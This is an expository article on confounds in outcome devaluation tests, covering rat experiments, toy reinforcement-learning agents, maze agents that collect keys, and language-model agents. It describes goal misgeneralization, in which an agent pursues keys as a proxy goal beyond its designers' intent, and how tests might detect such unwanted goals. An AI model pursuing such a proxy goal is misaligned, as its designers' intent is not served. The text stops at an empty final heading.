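# Confounds in devaluation and revaluation tests of artificial agents

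## What a devaluation test is and how its result can mislead

An outcome devaluation test is an experiment to find out whether an agent acts for the sake of an outcome. An animal, a person or a computer program first learns an action that earns some outcome. The experimenter then makes that outcome worthless and checks whether the agent keeps doing the action. If it stops, researchers usually conclude that it had been acting for the sake of the outcome, and if it continues, that the action no longer depends on its outcome. Psychologists developed the test with rats that pressed levers for food. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe it as the traditional gold standard for showing that a subject predicts the specific outcomes of its actions.

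An artificial agent that learns from reward often has to master intermediate steps, such as fetching a key before it can open a chest. Its designers want a devaluation test to find out whether it would still fetch keys once chests were worth nothing. The result can mislead them, because an action can become less frequent for reasons unrelated to the outcome's value, and can persist in an agent that does act for the outcome.

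### The procedure

The test has three steps:

1. Train the agent to take an action that earns an outcome.
2. Lower the worth of the outcome while the agent has no opportunity to take the action.
3. Let the agent act again, but withhold the outcome.

The first step, training, creates the history whose effect the experimenter wants to test. The length of training matters, though less predictably than textbooks once suggested. In an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, which Dolan and Dayan (2013) review in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, people with little training responded when the outcome lost its value, and people with extensive training did not. But Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, cite five attempts by de Wit and colleagues to produce habits in healthy people by overtraining, all of which failed. An experimenter therefore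 cannot tell from the amount of training what controls an action.

In the second step, an experimenter working with rats might pair the food with illness, away from the levers. With people, experimenters often feed the subject one food until they want no more of it. This step must be separate from the action. If a rat pressed the lever and then ate a pellet that made it sick, it would press less because pressing had been punished, which would show only that bad experiences discourage whatever came before them. With the lever out of reach, the pellet's new value can affect pressing only if the rat knows that pressing brings the pellet.

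The third step, an extinction test, protects that inference. In a rat experiment in *Stimulus control of habits*, one group received lithium chloride, which induces nausea, and came to eat fewer sucrose pellets than a control group that received ordinary salt. In extinction both groups pressed the correct lever about equally, so the aversion to the pellets had no detectable effect on pressing. In a later test with pellets, the averted rats pressed less than the controls. An experimenter who had run only this second test would have concluded that pressing depended on the pellets' current value. The rat study *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* attributes a similar pattern to direct punishment, in which the unpleasant pellet arrives after the press and immediately weakens the habit.

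### Goals, habits and two ways of computing value

Under Dolan and Dayan's criteria, an action is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its outcome and the agent desires that outcome at the moment of choice. With a habit, past reward has attached the action to the situation in which the agent learned it, and the situation now triggers it whatever the outcome is worth. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, treat the difference as one of degree, because in practice goal-directed actions also happen in familiar places and habits usually have a long history of reward.

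Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents can learn from reward, supplies two computations that researchers commonly match to this pair. A model-based agent learns what leads to what, and works out the value of an action when it has to choose. In a task with a single step, it computes

Q(a) = Σ P(o | a) · r(o),

where P(o | a) is the learned probability that action a brings outcome o, and r(o) is the present worth of o. (In longer tasks the sum also takes in the discounted value of whatever comes afterwards.) A model-free agent stores Q(a) directly. Each time it takes the action and receives a reward r, it corrects the stored number by

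Q(a) ← Q(a) + η · [r − Q(a)],

where η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose now that r(o) drops to zero. In the first formula the value of the action changes as soon as the agent registers the drop. In the second, nothing happens to Q(a) until the agent takes the action again and collects the poorer reward. The devaluation test exploits this gap.

"Goal-directed" and "habit" describe what an action responds to, while "model-based" and "model-free" describe how an agent arrives at a value, so the two pairs of terms are not synonyms. A devaluation test measures what the action responds to. Any conclusion about how the agent arrived at the value is an inference, and it fails for some agents. For example, an agent that stores predictions of which outcomes will follow (the successor representation) can change its behavior when an outcome loses its reward, without any planning.

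Devaluation is one kind of revaluation. Reward revaluation raises or lowers the worth of an outcome. Dolan and Dayan describe rats that learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for a sodium solution. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, these rats pressed more than rats that had worked for plain water, even though no liquid came. Transition revaluation leaves the outcome's worth alone and changes what leads to it, for example by blocking a route or by making food arrive whether or not the animal presses. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, explain why agents that rely on stored values have difficulty with both kinds. A local change in the world usually requires only a local change in an agent's model, but stored values depend on long chains of later events, so the agent must relearn many of them.

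### A toy agent

Suppose an agent can take action A to earn outcome X, take action B to earn outcome Y, or wait. Each outcome is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.5. The agent chooses by a softmax rule, which gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × value). A higher β makes the agent favour better options more strongly. With β = 4, the weights are exp(4) = 54.6 for A and for B, and exp(2) = 7.4 for waiting. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.47 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.06 for waiting.

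Suppose X becomes worthless and all learning is switched off. If the agent is model-based and has registered the change, the value of A is 0 and its weight is exp(0) = 1, so the agent chooses A with probability 0.02, B with 0.87 and waiting with 0.12. A model-free agent cannot relearn, so it still chooses A with probability 0.47. The fall from 0.47 to 0.02 is a devaluation effect, which is a drop in the probability of the action that earned the devalued outcome, measured against a suitable control. For artificial agents, the natural control is a matched copy that goes through everything except the manipulation under study.

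In the same example, leaving learning on can make the two kinds of agent indistinguishable. If the model-free agent has a learning rate of 0.2 and each choice of A delivers the now worthless X, then after ten choices of A the stored value has dropped from 1 to 0.11 and the probability of A is again 0.02.

Withholding the outcomes does not by itself stop an agent from learning during the test, because a learning program may treat a missing outcome as a reward of zero. After ten unrewarded choices of A and ten of B, the model-free agent picks A with probability 0.15, although it has received no information about X's worth. Animals also learn from missing rewards, which is one reason for training them on two levers with different foods. With an artificial agent, the experimenter can prevent this learning by freezing the network's weights, the numbers set by training. A language-model agent needs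 a further precaution, because its input may contain a record of its own recent actions and their results. Schulz and Scheuber propose testing without any feedback, so that the agent learns nothing from the test.

### Keys, chests and artificial agents

An experiment that did not use devaluation best shows why researchers would devalue an outcome for an artificial agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play a maze game from its screen image. The mazes held keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and only chests earned reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a sound policy. At test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half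 of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

Langosco and colleagues say this agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were easier to learn to pursue because they gave a more frequent signal than chests. The training mazes could have done little to correct this error. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a similar environment, compares a true goal of collecting chests with a proxy goal that also rewards collecting keys. The two goals lead to much the same behaviour in most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, but to different behaviour in most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests.

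Langosco and colleagues changed the environment but not the value of the chests. Their result shows that the agent collected keys it could not use, but not whether its key-collecting depended on the chests' value. At least three kinds of agent would behave this way: one that habitually goes to any key in sight, one that pursues keys as a goal in their own right, and one that collects keys to open chests but badly misjudges how many it needs. If the chests became worthless and the agent registered this, only the third would lose its reason to collect keys.

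*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the same question open for a language model. It tested GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, in small mazes presented as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Removing the door changed what the key led to, but not how much reaching the goal square mattered.

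To turn the maze game into a devaluation test, an experimenter would have to make chests worthless and then count key pickups. Deleting the chest reward from the game's code would not work, because a frozen network like the one Langosco and colleagues trained receives only the screen image, which would stay the same. The agent would go on fetching keys whatever its goal was. An artificial agent can receive a devaluation through what it observes (such as a message or a change in the chest's appearance), through a separate goal input that specifies what currently counts as success, or through further training that updates its weights.

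### Two kinds of error

A spurious devaluation effect is a drop in an action caused by something other than the outcome's lower value. For example, further training meant to devalue chests might also damage the network's ability to steer, so that the agent picks up fewer keys. The experimenter would then conclude that the agent collected keys only for the sake of chests, and would expect it to ignore keys wherever chests have no value. But the agent may have had a habit or goal of collecting keys that it can no longer carry out. For anyone concerned about unwanted goals, this is the more dangerous mistake, because the experimenter judges a tendency harmless when it could return once the agent can steer again.

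A masked devaluation effect is the reverse: the agent does depend on the outcome's worth, but the test fails to show it. A model-based version of the toy agent that never learns of X's fall still computes a value of 1 for A and chooses it with probability 0.47, the same as the model-free version. A milder form of this problem occurs in animal research. Rats often continued to work at a reduced rate for a food that experimenters had paired with a toxin, and some researchers took the remaining responses as a sign of habit. Eder and Dignath urge caution about this interpretation, because the devaluation was typically incomplete and because an animal may keep pressing to find out whether the lever still yields nothing. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* reports a check for incomplete devaluation, in which rats had free access to both foods after the extinction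 test and experimenters measured how much of each they ate.

When the effect of devaluation is masked in an artificial agent, observers may wrongly conclude that the agent now values keys as an end in themselves or fetches them automatically. Its designers might then try to train away a goal that it does not have. Lack of ability can mislead in the same way. Arghal and colleagues warn that when an agent consistently fails at a task, observers may mistake limited capability for a lack of goal-directed behaviour. An agent too weak to work out that worthless chests make keys pointless would fail a devaluation test.

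Genuine persistence is also ambiguous, because an agent would keep fetching keys after chests lose their worth whether it does so from habit or pursues keys as an independent goal. To tell which, the experimenter has to devalue the keys. The agent should then stop if keys are its goal and continue if fetching them is a habit.

A matched copy guards against some of these mistakes if the experimenter chooses the right one. Schulz and Scheuber point out that comparing an agent with an untreated copy shows that its history caused a difference, but not which part of its history did. An agent that has gone through devaluation training differs from its untreated copy in the worth of chests and in having had thousands of extra training steps. A better control is a copy that receives the same number of extra steps on the same mazes, with chests still worth their original reward.

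## Changes in the test situation: generalization decrement

Devaluing an outcome nearly always changes something else. A rat that has just eaten its fill is in a different bodily state from the hungry rat that learned to press the lever. Painting a chest grey to mark it as worthless changes the pixels on the screen, and telling a language model that chests no longer give reward lengthens its prompt. What an agent has learned tends to weaken when the cues present during learning change, which psychologists call generalization decrement. The effect can reduce an action even if the outcome's value has no influence on that action, and an experimenter who compares the test with the last day of training will mistake the drop for a devaluation effect.

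Generalization decrement is simplest to explain for habits, because the training situation triggers them. That situation includes whatever was regularly present while the animal learned, such as the chamber, its smell, perhaps a tone, and the animal's own hunger. If part of it is missing, the rest triggers the habit less strongly and the animal responds less. In the main experiment in *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned one response to one signal and a different response to another, for the same outcome. Each signal still triggered its own response after the outcome had lost its value, which shows how closely a habit can follow its stimulus.

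### The toy agent among unfamiliar cues

The toy agent from the previous section chooses A (which earns X), B (which earns Y) or waiting, with values 1, 1 and 0.5 and β = 4. One simple way to represent generalization decrement is to have unfamiliar cues cut β × value to a quarter of its original size for every option, as though the agent only partly recognised where it was. The exponents fall from 4 to 1 for A and B and from 2 to 0.5 for waiting. The weights become 2.72, 2.72 and 1.65, which gives probabilities of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23. The probability of A falls from 0.47 to 0.38 even though X is still worth 1.

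The fall is larger for an agent with more waiting options. With eight instead of one, the same change of cues cuts the probability of A by more than half, from 0.32 to 0.15. An agent in a maze is closer to this case because it can always wander down another corridor.

The next table shows the probability of A in the original three-option version for the model-based and model-free agents, again with learning switched off.

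| Agent | Familiar cues, X worth 1 | Familiar cues, X worthless | Changed cues, X worth 1 | Changed cues, X worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Model-free | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

If an experimenter devalues X, changes the cues in the process and compares the result with training, the model-free agent's rate of choosing X falls from 0.47 to 0.38. This is a spurious devaluation effect. In the model-based agent, the same change of cues hides part of a real effect. Devaluing X lowers this agent's rate of choosing it by 0.45 when the cues are familiar, but by only 0.20 when they have changed. A larger change in cues would shrink the effect further, until the agent chose all three options equally often regardless of X's value.

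### Hunger and thirst as cues

Feeding an animal to devalue a food also changes its hunger. In 1995 Dickinson and colleagues trained hungry rats extensively to press a lever for food pellets and then tested some of them sated. The sated rats pressed somewhat less in extinction, whether or not they had previously had a chance to learn what the pellets were worth to them in that state. Several researchers concluded from results like this that motivation acts on habits directly. Niv, Dayan and Joel, in *The Effects of Motivation on Extensively Trained Behavior*, pointed out that a fall in pressing after feeding fits three different hypotheses:

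- **Outcome-specific control:** the animal's state changes how much it wants this particular outcome, and so how hard it works for it.
- **General drive:** deprivation energises all of the animal's current behaviour, and satiety reduces all of it.
- **Generalization decrement:** the animal's state was part of the situation in which it learned, so any change of state weakens the response.

Niv and colleagues then worked out what each hypothesis predicts for different shifts between training and test. Sucrose pellets are dry and so relevant only to hunger, while a sucrose solution is relevant to both hunger and thirst.

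| Hypothesis | Down-shift (hunger to satiety) | Up-shift (satiety to thirst) | Side-shift (hunger to thirst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-specific control | Less pressing | Pellets: no change. Solution: more | Pellets: less. Solution: no change |
| General drive | Less pressing | More pressing | Not known |
| Generalization decrement | Less pressing | Less pressing | Less pressing |

All three hypotheses predict less pressing after a down-shift, so finding that rats press less after being fed does not show which is right. The general-drive prediction for a side-shift is unknown because nobody has an independent measure of how much drive thirst produces compared with hunger.

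Niv and colleagues ran one experiment with a side-shift and one with an up-shift. In both, they gave rats fifteen sessions of lever training, most of them on a schedule that rewarded the first press after a random interval averaging 30 seconds. They chose this training because it promotes habits. Before the test, they also put the rats in the chamber several times without the lever or food, so that the rats would stop expecting food merely because they were there.

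In the side-shift experiment, the rats learned while hungry, with a sucrose solution as the outcome. At test, six rats were still hungry and seven were thirsty instead. The thirsty rats pressed significantly less over fifteen minutes of extinction, but the two groups drank similar amounts when given free access to the solution immediately afterwards. The difference in pressing remained after statistical correction for how much each rat drank. The thirsty rats did not visit the food tray more often either, so tray visits had not displaced pressing. Because the solution had kept its value, outcome-specific control predicts no change in pressing, whereas generalization decrement predicts the observed fall.

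In the up-shift experiment, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty learned to press for either pellets or solution. The experimenters then withheld water from some of them for about a day, which left five thirsty and four undeprived rats that had worked for solution, and five of each that had worked for pellets. Thirsty rats drank more of the solution than undeprived rats did but ate about as many pellets, so the shift had raised the value of the solution but not of the pellets. Pressing did not differ significantly between the groups, and the thirsty rats that had worked for solution tended, if anything, to press less.

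Niv and colleagues concluded that motivation affects extensively trained behaviour through general drive and generalization decrement, not by setting the value of the outcome. On their account, thirst in the up-shift experiment increased pressing by adding drive and reduced it by changing the situation, and the two effects cancelled out.

The side-shift result is the better evidence for generalization decrement, although it comes from thirteen rats and assumes that hunger and thirst produce about the same drive. If a day without water drives a rat less than restricted feeding does, lower drive caused some of the fall. The up-shift result is harder to interpret because it would look the same if neither drive nor generalization decrement had any effect, and a modest difference could easily have gone undetected in groups of four or five rats.

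Niv and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which moderately trained, goal-directed rats showed neither effect as long as they had not experienced the outcome in their new state. If that holds generally, generalization decrement mainly weakens habits. That would seriously confound the test, because a habit that weakens at test looks like an action that depends on its outcome.

### When a new place changes the kind of control

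Besides raising or lowering the rate of responding, a change of cues can determine whether a response is a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments from Bouton's laboratory in which the contexts were sets of test chambers that looked, smelled and felt different.

In one experiment, Steinfeld and Bouton gave rats a little lever training in context A and then a lot of training on the same lever in context B. They then paired the food pellets with illness in both contexts, while a control group received the pellets and the illness unpaired. When tested in B, rats with the aversion pressed about as much as the controls, as expected of a habit. In A, they pressed less than the controls, so the same response was goal-directed there. A companion experiment found a habit in B and a goal-directed action in a third context,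 C, where the rats had never had lever training.

In Bouton's interpretation, a habit leaves the animal's earlier knowledge of what pressing the lever earns intact, and suppresses the use of that knowledge only in the place where the habit formed. Goal-directed control therefore carries over to new places better than habit does. His definition of context also includes the passage of time, drugs, stress and the animal's state of deprivation.

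This creates a problem that an ordinary control group does not solve. Both groups were tested in context C, away from where they had learned the habit, so the change of context cannot explain why the rats with the aversion pressed less, and the devaluation effect was real. But an experimenter who trained the rats in B and tested them only in C would report that their pressing was goal-directed, when in B it was a habit.

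Even an unexpected meal can have this effect. In another experiment that Bouton describes, extended training made lever pressing a habit, and a taste aversion to the pellets did not reduce it. The aversion did reduce pressing in rats that had the same training but ate a different food in their home cage for 30 minutes just before the test. Experimenters who devalue a food by satiety often feed the comparison group an irrelevant food, so the control treatment may itself turn a habit back into a goal-directed action. Bouton suggests that something similar may explain why de Wit and colleagues failed five times to produce habits in people. Habits may have formed, and some feature of the procedure may have made the actions goal-directed again.

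A new context does not always restore goal-directed control. *Contextual control of instrumental actions and habits* (Thrailkill and Bouton, 2014) reports that both moderately and extensively trained rats pressed less in a neutral chamber than in their training chamber, but only the moderately trained rats showed a devaluation effect. The extensively trained rats' habit weakened but remained a habit. It is unclear why habits became goal-directed in the later experiments but not in this one, so an experimenter cannot predict whether a new test situation will weaken a habit or restore goal-directed control.

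A context can also hide goal-directed control. In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats* (Kendig, Cheung and colleagues, 2016), rats ate biscuits, crisps and jelly sweets in one chamber and chow in another. In a third setting, they then learned to press one lever for grain pellets and another for sucrose solution. After eating or drinking their fill of one reward, they pressed its lever less than the other in the training setting and the chow chamber, but pressed the two about equally in the junk-food chamber. Total pressing was the same in all three places, so a check on the overall response rate would have missed the impairment. The chow chamber also differed from the training setting, so the change of setting alone cannot explain the result, and what the rats had eaten in the junk-food chamber evidently mattered.

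### Where and when the agent learned that the outcome lost its worth

Where devaluation takes place matters, as well as where the test takes place. Rats learn to press one lever for grain pellets and another for sugar pellets, then eat one of the two foods freely for an hour in a separate feeding cage. When tested immediately or two hours later, they press the lever for that food less than the other lever. Five hours later, they no longer distinguish reliably between the levers, although they still eat less of that food than of the other. The same pattern appears when the experimenter holds the time of day constant.

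The five-hour failure disappears if the rats eat their fill in the lever chamber. Rats treated this way still favour the lever for the other food five hours later, while rats that ate in the feeding cage do not. One plausible explanation is that after five hours the rat has two memories of the food, one as desirable and one as something it has had enough of, and its surroundings determine which one it uses. Rats that ate in the lever chamber had training, devaluation and test in the same place, so we cannot tell from this result whether devaluation has to match the training situation or the test situation.

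Recovering from a large meal should not turn a goal-directed action into a habit, so it would be a mistake to call the rats with the five-hour delay habitual. Garrett (2023) makes a related point with a simulated agent. The agent groups its experiences by the hidden circumstances that seem to have caused them, and it chooses only by model-based planning. After overtraining, it keeps working for a devalued outcome even though it passes a consumption test, as if it had a habit. This can happen because the agent assigns events to different circumstances, so a loss of value learned in one need not apply in another. The apparent habit also depends on contextual cues, as it does in the laboratory.

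An experimenter can therefore separate the devaluation too far from the action, although the test requires some separation. The agent has to learn the outcome's new value in circumstances that it treats as the same as those of the test.

### Pixels, unfamiliar states and prompts

For a network that plays from the screen image, devaluing chests means changing the image. One can teach the agent, in rooms without keys, that grey chests give no reward, then put grey chests in the test mazes. If the agent picks up fewer keys, it may have inferred that keys are useless when chests are worthless. But the grey patches may instead cause it to misread the maze, for instance because they resemble walls, so that it steers badly and reaches fewer keys. This could happen even if the agent collected keys purely out of habit.

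Changes of reward also confound tests later in an episode, by leading the agent into states it seldom met in training. In the maze game of Langosco and colleagues, an agent that has stopped opening chests keeps its keys, so its inventory display fills up. This probably happened rarely in training, when chests outnumbered keys. A fuller display might strengthen the agent's occasional habit of chasing the keys shown there, so that it leaves the remaining keys in the maze uncollected. The drop in pickups would then be a side effect of the agent no longer opening chests.

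The experimenter can reduce this second problem by comparing the two agents' behaviour before their paths diverge. If the game allows saved positions, the treated agent and its matched copy can start from the same position with the same keys, and the experimenter can record only their next few moves. Counting keys over a whole episode mixes the agent's response to the chests' worth with its response to the unusual situations that this first response leads to.

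A language-model agent is usually told about the devaluation in text, and a sentence saying that chests now give no reward changes more than the stated reward. It lengthens the prompt, moves other instructions further from the end, and may introduce a format the agent has not seen in this task. Removing a tool to make an outcome unobtainable changes the list of available tools, and this alone may change how the agent chooses among the remaining ones. In long runs, the agent's earlier actions stay in its input, so one unusual step at the start becomes part of the situation in which it takes all the later ones.

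The experimenter has to measure how much irrelevant changes affect the agent under study, because the size of the effect may differ between agents. A network trained on mazes with many colours may barely react to a grey chest, while one trained on mazes with a single colour may fail completely.

### A sham change of equal size

The most direct control is a sham change, which alters the situation as much as the devaluation does but doesn't change the outcome's value. In the experiment by Niv and colleagues, the shift from hunger to thirst served as a sham change of bodily state, because sucrose solution was as attractive to thirsty rats as to hungry ones.

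For the maze agent, the experimenter would make two copies of the trained network and train both further in the same rooms without keys, for the same number of steps. One copy learns that grey chests give no reward, and the other learns that blue chests give the usual reward. The experimenter then tests each copy in mazes with chests of its new colour, and also with chests of the original colour to detect any damage from the extra training. In further pairs of copies, the colours swap roles, in case grey is harder to see than blue. All weights stay frozen during the tests.

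The probability of the action under each condition then separates into two differences:

generalization decrement = P(action | original cues) − P(action | sham change)

devaluation effect = P(action | sham change) − P(action | devaluation).

In the toy example, the decrement is 0.47 − 0.38 = 0.09 for both agents. The devaluation effect is 0.38 − 0.19 (about 0.20 before rounding) for the model-based agent and zero for the model-free one. The sham removes the spurious effect. It does not recover the part of the real effect that the changed cues hide, so a small remaining difference is weak evidence that the agent is largely insensitive to the outcome's value.

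"Equal size" is hard to define, because two colour changes that affect the same number of pixels may disturb a network to very different degrees. A better measure is the agent's behaviour where keys and chests are irrelevant, such as how quickly it reaches the exit of an otherwise empty maze with a grey or a blue chest in view. If the grey chest slows the agent more, the blue one is too mild to serve as a sham.

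A single sham sentence is not enough for language models, because their choices can depend on wording in ways that are hard to foresee. The experimenter should write perhaps twenty neutral messages of the same length and format as the devaluation message, place them at the same point in the prompt, and record how often the agent takes the action after each. A neutral message might announce that the walls have a new colour or that chests still give the usual reward. It should contain nothing that reads like a goal, because a language-model agent may start to pursue it. The devaluation message has had an effect of its own if its result lies clearly outside the range of the neutral ones. It should also be tested in several wordings, since the agent's response to it can depend on wording too.

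A sham cannot show that the agent's kind of control has stayed the same. Just as rats became sensitive to devaluation after an irrelevant meal, an agent might respond to any surprising change, including a well-matched sham, by reconsidering what it would otherwise do automatically. The comparison between sham and devaluation would still be sound, but it would describe the surprised agent rather than the undisturbed one.

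### Familiar devaluations and varied training

To learn how the agent behaves when a change of situation hasn't disturbed it, the experimenter has to keep the test as close as possible to training. The rat experiments suggest devaluing the outcome in the test situation with the lever absent. Bouton and his colleagues gave the aversion treatment in every context they later used for testing, so a rat could not treat the aversion as limited to other places. A maze agent could meet worthless chests in the test mazes, with the keys removed and the chests already unlocked. The agent would then learn the chests' new value without collecting keys, while the walls, colours and layout stayed the same.

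A language-model agent can receive the devaluation through a channel it already knows. If every prompt during training includes a status line with the current value of a chest, the experimenter can devalue the chest at test by changing only that number. The length, position and format of the prompt stay the same, as does the list of tools. The line should show the same value throughout training, because an agent that has seen the value rise and fall, and has earned reward accordingly, may learn a direct response to the number, which the test would then measure.

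Varying the cues during training can reduce the decrement. Todd, Winterbauer and Bouton, in *Effects of the amount of acquisition and contextual generalization on the renewal*, found that rats trained in several contexts recovered more of their lever pressing in a new context after extinction in another. An artificial agent could likewise train with chests of many colours, all worth the same, or with many phrasings of the same instructions. A new colour or phrasing at test would then be a kind of change the agent had already met in training.

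Varied training helps only with changes that resemble the variation in training. An agent used to chests in ten colours may still be disrupted by a chest with a cross through it. Varied training is also only an option before the agent is trained. Someone who receives a finished agent and wants to know why it collects keys cannot retrain it on varied mazes without altering the behaviour in question, and has to rely on a sham change and a familiar test situation instead.

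## A general fall in motivation or ability

Devaluation can leave an agent less willing or able to do anything. A rat that still feels sick after an injection of lithium chloride will press any lever less, whichever food the lever earns. A rat that has just eaten for an hour has less reason to work for any food, possibly because its general drive is lower. Niv and colleagues credit this idea to the psychologist Clark Hull. An experimenter who observes only one action cannot tell a general fall in motivation or ability from a devaluation effect.

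Lingering sickness is fairly easy to control for by giving a control group the pellets and the illness at separate times, as in Bouton's experiments. The general effect of a meal is harder to separate from the devaluation.

### Sated on one food, tested on the lever for another

Lingawi, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*, showed how large the general effect of a meal can be. Their first experiment used 24 hungry rats and three kinds of pellet (grain, purified and chocolate), whose roles varied from rat to rat. The rats first learned that a sound predicted one food, the signal food. They then learned to press a lever for a second food, the lever food. The third food was not used in training.

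Just before the test, eight rats ate the signal food freely for an hour, eight ate the third food, and eight had no such meal. None had a free meal of the lever food. The experimenters then gave all the rats access to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, and played the sound from time to time.

The researchers wanted to study general Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, in which a signal for one food makes an animal work harder for another. The sound increased pressing in the unfed rats (F(1,7) = 23.8, p < 0.001) but not in either fed group, and this difference was significant (F(1,21) = 12.7, p < 0.01). More important for devaluation tests, the fed rats pressed far less than the unfed rats when there was no sound, both in the first three minutes (F(1,21) = 36.5, p < 0.001) and in the two minutes before each sound (F(1,21) = 34.4, p < 0.001). The two fed groups did not differ.

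The rats that ate the third food pressed the lever less, but pressing had never earned that food, so its lower value cannot explain the fall. If the experimenters had instead fed rats the food that pressing earned and compared them with unfed rats, they would have found a similar or larger fall, and might have attributed all of it to devaluation.

The experiment shows that the fall was general, but it does not show that lower drive caused all of it. In a consumption test, rats that had filled up on one food ate more of the other (F(1,21) = 46.5), so they could tell the foods apart. But all three foods were pellets, and a full rat may want every kind of pellet somewhat less. The fed rats had also just come from another room and were less hungry than during training, so generalization decrement may have contributed.

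Two further experiments used two levers that earned different foods. The researchers tried to keep pressing high by also training both levers with a third food, on which they never sated the rats. Satiety still cut pressing severely, but when the rats filled up on only one of the two lever foods, most of the fall was on the lever for that food. The method of devaluation also affects how much pressing falls. Lingawi and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study by Holland, who paired a food with illness and found little or no fall in baseline pressing.

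### One action or two

The toy agent shows why a single lever is not enough. Suppose it can choose only A or wait, with values of 1 and 0.5 and β = 4 as before. It then chooses A with probability 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4) = 0.88. If the value of A drops by 0.6, to 0.4, its weight falls to exp(1.6) = 5.0 and its probability to 5.0 / (5.0 + 7.4) = 0.40. Only the value of A changes in this calculation, so the result is the same whether only X has lost value or the agent has lost interest in every outcome it could work for.

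With B on offer as well, the two cases look different.

| What has changed | A | B | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| A alone loses 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| A and B both lose 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

After the general drop, the agent chooses A much less often, and its choices of B fall by exactly as much. An experimenter who recorded only A could mistake this for a devaluation effect.

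The figures assume that waiting keeps its value. If waiting also lost 0.6, every weight would shrink by the same factor and the probabilities would not change. A general drop changes this agent's choices only if at least one option is unaffected. That option is resting for a sated rat and often stopping for an artificial agent.

### Lower rewards and the option to stop

Many reinforcement-learning tasks let the agent end an episode early, after which it receives no more reward. Suppose an agent can either work for ten more steps at a reward of 0.1 each, for a total of 1, or stop for 0. With β = 4, it carries on with probability 0.98. If the reward for every step falls by 0.2, the total for carrying on becomes −1 and the probability drops to 0.02. The agent's skills and its knowledge of the task are unchanged.

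*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small environments for diagnosing learning algorithms, includes a pair of environments that isolates this effect. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. All rewards are +1 in one environment and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards stopping does badly in the first and well in the second. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows the same effect in a simulated pendulum, where the search for a low-cost movement can settle on one that ends the episode early to avoid further costs. Rewards can also be shifted unintentionally. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that some methods for learning a reward from human preferences leave an arbitrary constant in it, and that this constant can determine whether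 stopping is desirable when episodes vary in length.

In the maze game, devaluing chests could shorten the episodes. If each step carries a small penalty and the agent can leave through an exit, the best policy once chests are worthless is to leave immediately. An agent that picks up keys purely out of habit then passes fewer keys on its way out, so it collects fewer even though the habit is as strong as before. The experimenter can remove the exit for the test or record what share of the keys within reach the agent picks up.

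Reward normalization, which rescales rewards during training, can have the opposite effect. For tasks that never end, *Reward Centering* (2024) recommends subtracting a running average from the rewards, and notes that this makes learning robust to a constant added to every reward. If every reward falls by 0.6, the average soon falls by 0.6 too, and the agent behaves as before.

The same arithmetic can weaken a devaluation. Suppose the average reward during training was 0.8, so a chest worth 1 counted as +0.2. The experimenter then trains the agent in rooms where the only chests are worthless. At first such a chest counts as −0.8, but its centred reward rises to 0 as the average in these rooms falls to 0. By then, the chest has lost only 0.2 on the centred scale instead of 1. Keeping the average fixed at 0.8 during this phase avoids the problem.

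### Damage from the update that delivers the devaluation

Further training changes the weights that store everything else the network has learned. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, measured the side effects of small updates in four open language models. They taught the models false facts, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. For each false fact, they trained on 150 questions about it and 500 questions about other subjects, included partly to protect the model's other knowledge. They then repeated questions that the model had answered correctly before the update. These questions were about facts up to five links from the false one, where two facts are linked if they share a person, place or thing. Across about 139,000 such tests, 36% of the answers became wrong, ranging from 21% for the most robust model to 52%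 for the least robust.

A fine-tuning run that teaches a language model that chests are worthless might do similar damage, for example by corrupting the knowledge that keys open chests. The agent would then stop fetching keys because it no longer knew what they were for, although it might want chests as much as ever. The figures from Zhang and colleagues don't show how large this effect would be, because they tested factual recall rather than action, and their updates taught falsehoods that conflicted with what the models knew. But their results make it unsafe to assume that an update changes only its target.

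The damage was more likely to affect facts whose answers appear in many other facts. Zhang and colleagues include 50 unrelated questions to detect a general collapse, but a model could pass such a check and still make many errors on subjects closer to the update. An experimenter should therefore test knowledge at several distances from the devalued outcome: what keys do, how other containers work, and something unrelated to the maze.

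Training can also penalise the model for changing its answers to a chosen set of prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested such a penalty on one model, using 100 prompts about well-connected facts. On average, 68% of previously correct answers became wrong with the penalty, compared with 80% without it. Erasing knowledge of an outcome may be a worse way to devalue it than changing a fact about it, since *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) found that removing facts from language models disrupted connected knowledge more than editing them did.

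### Agents that give up or refuse

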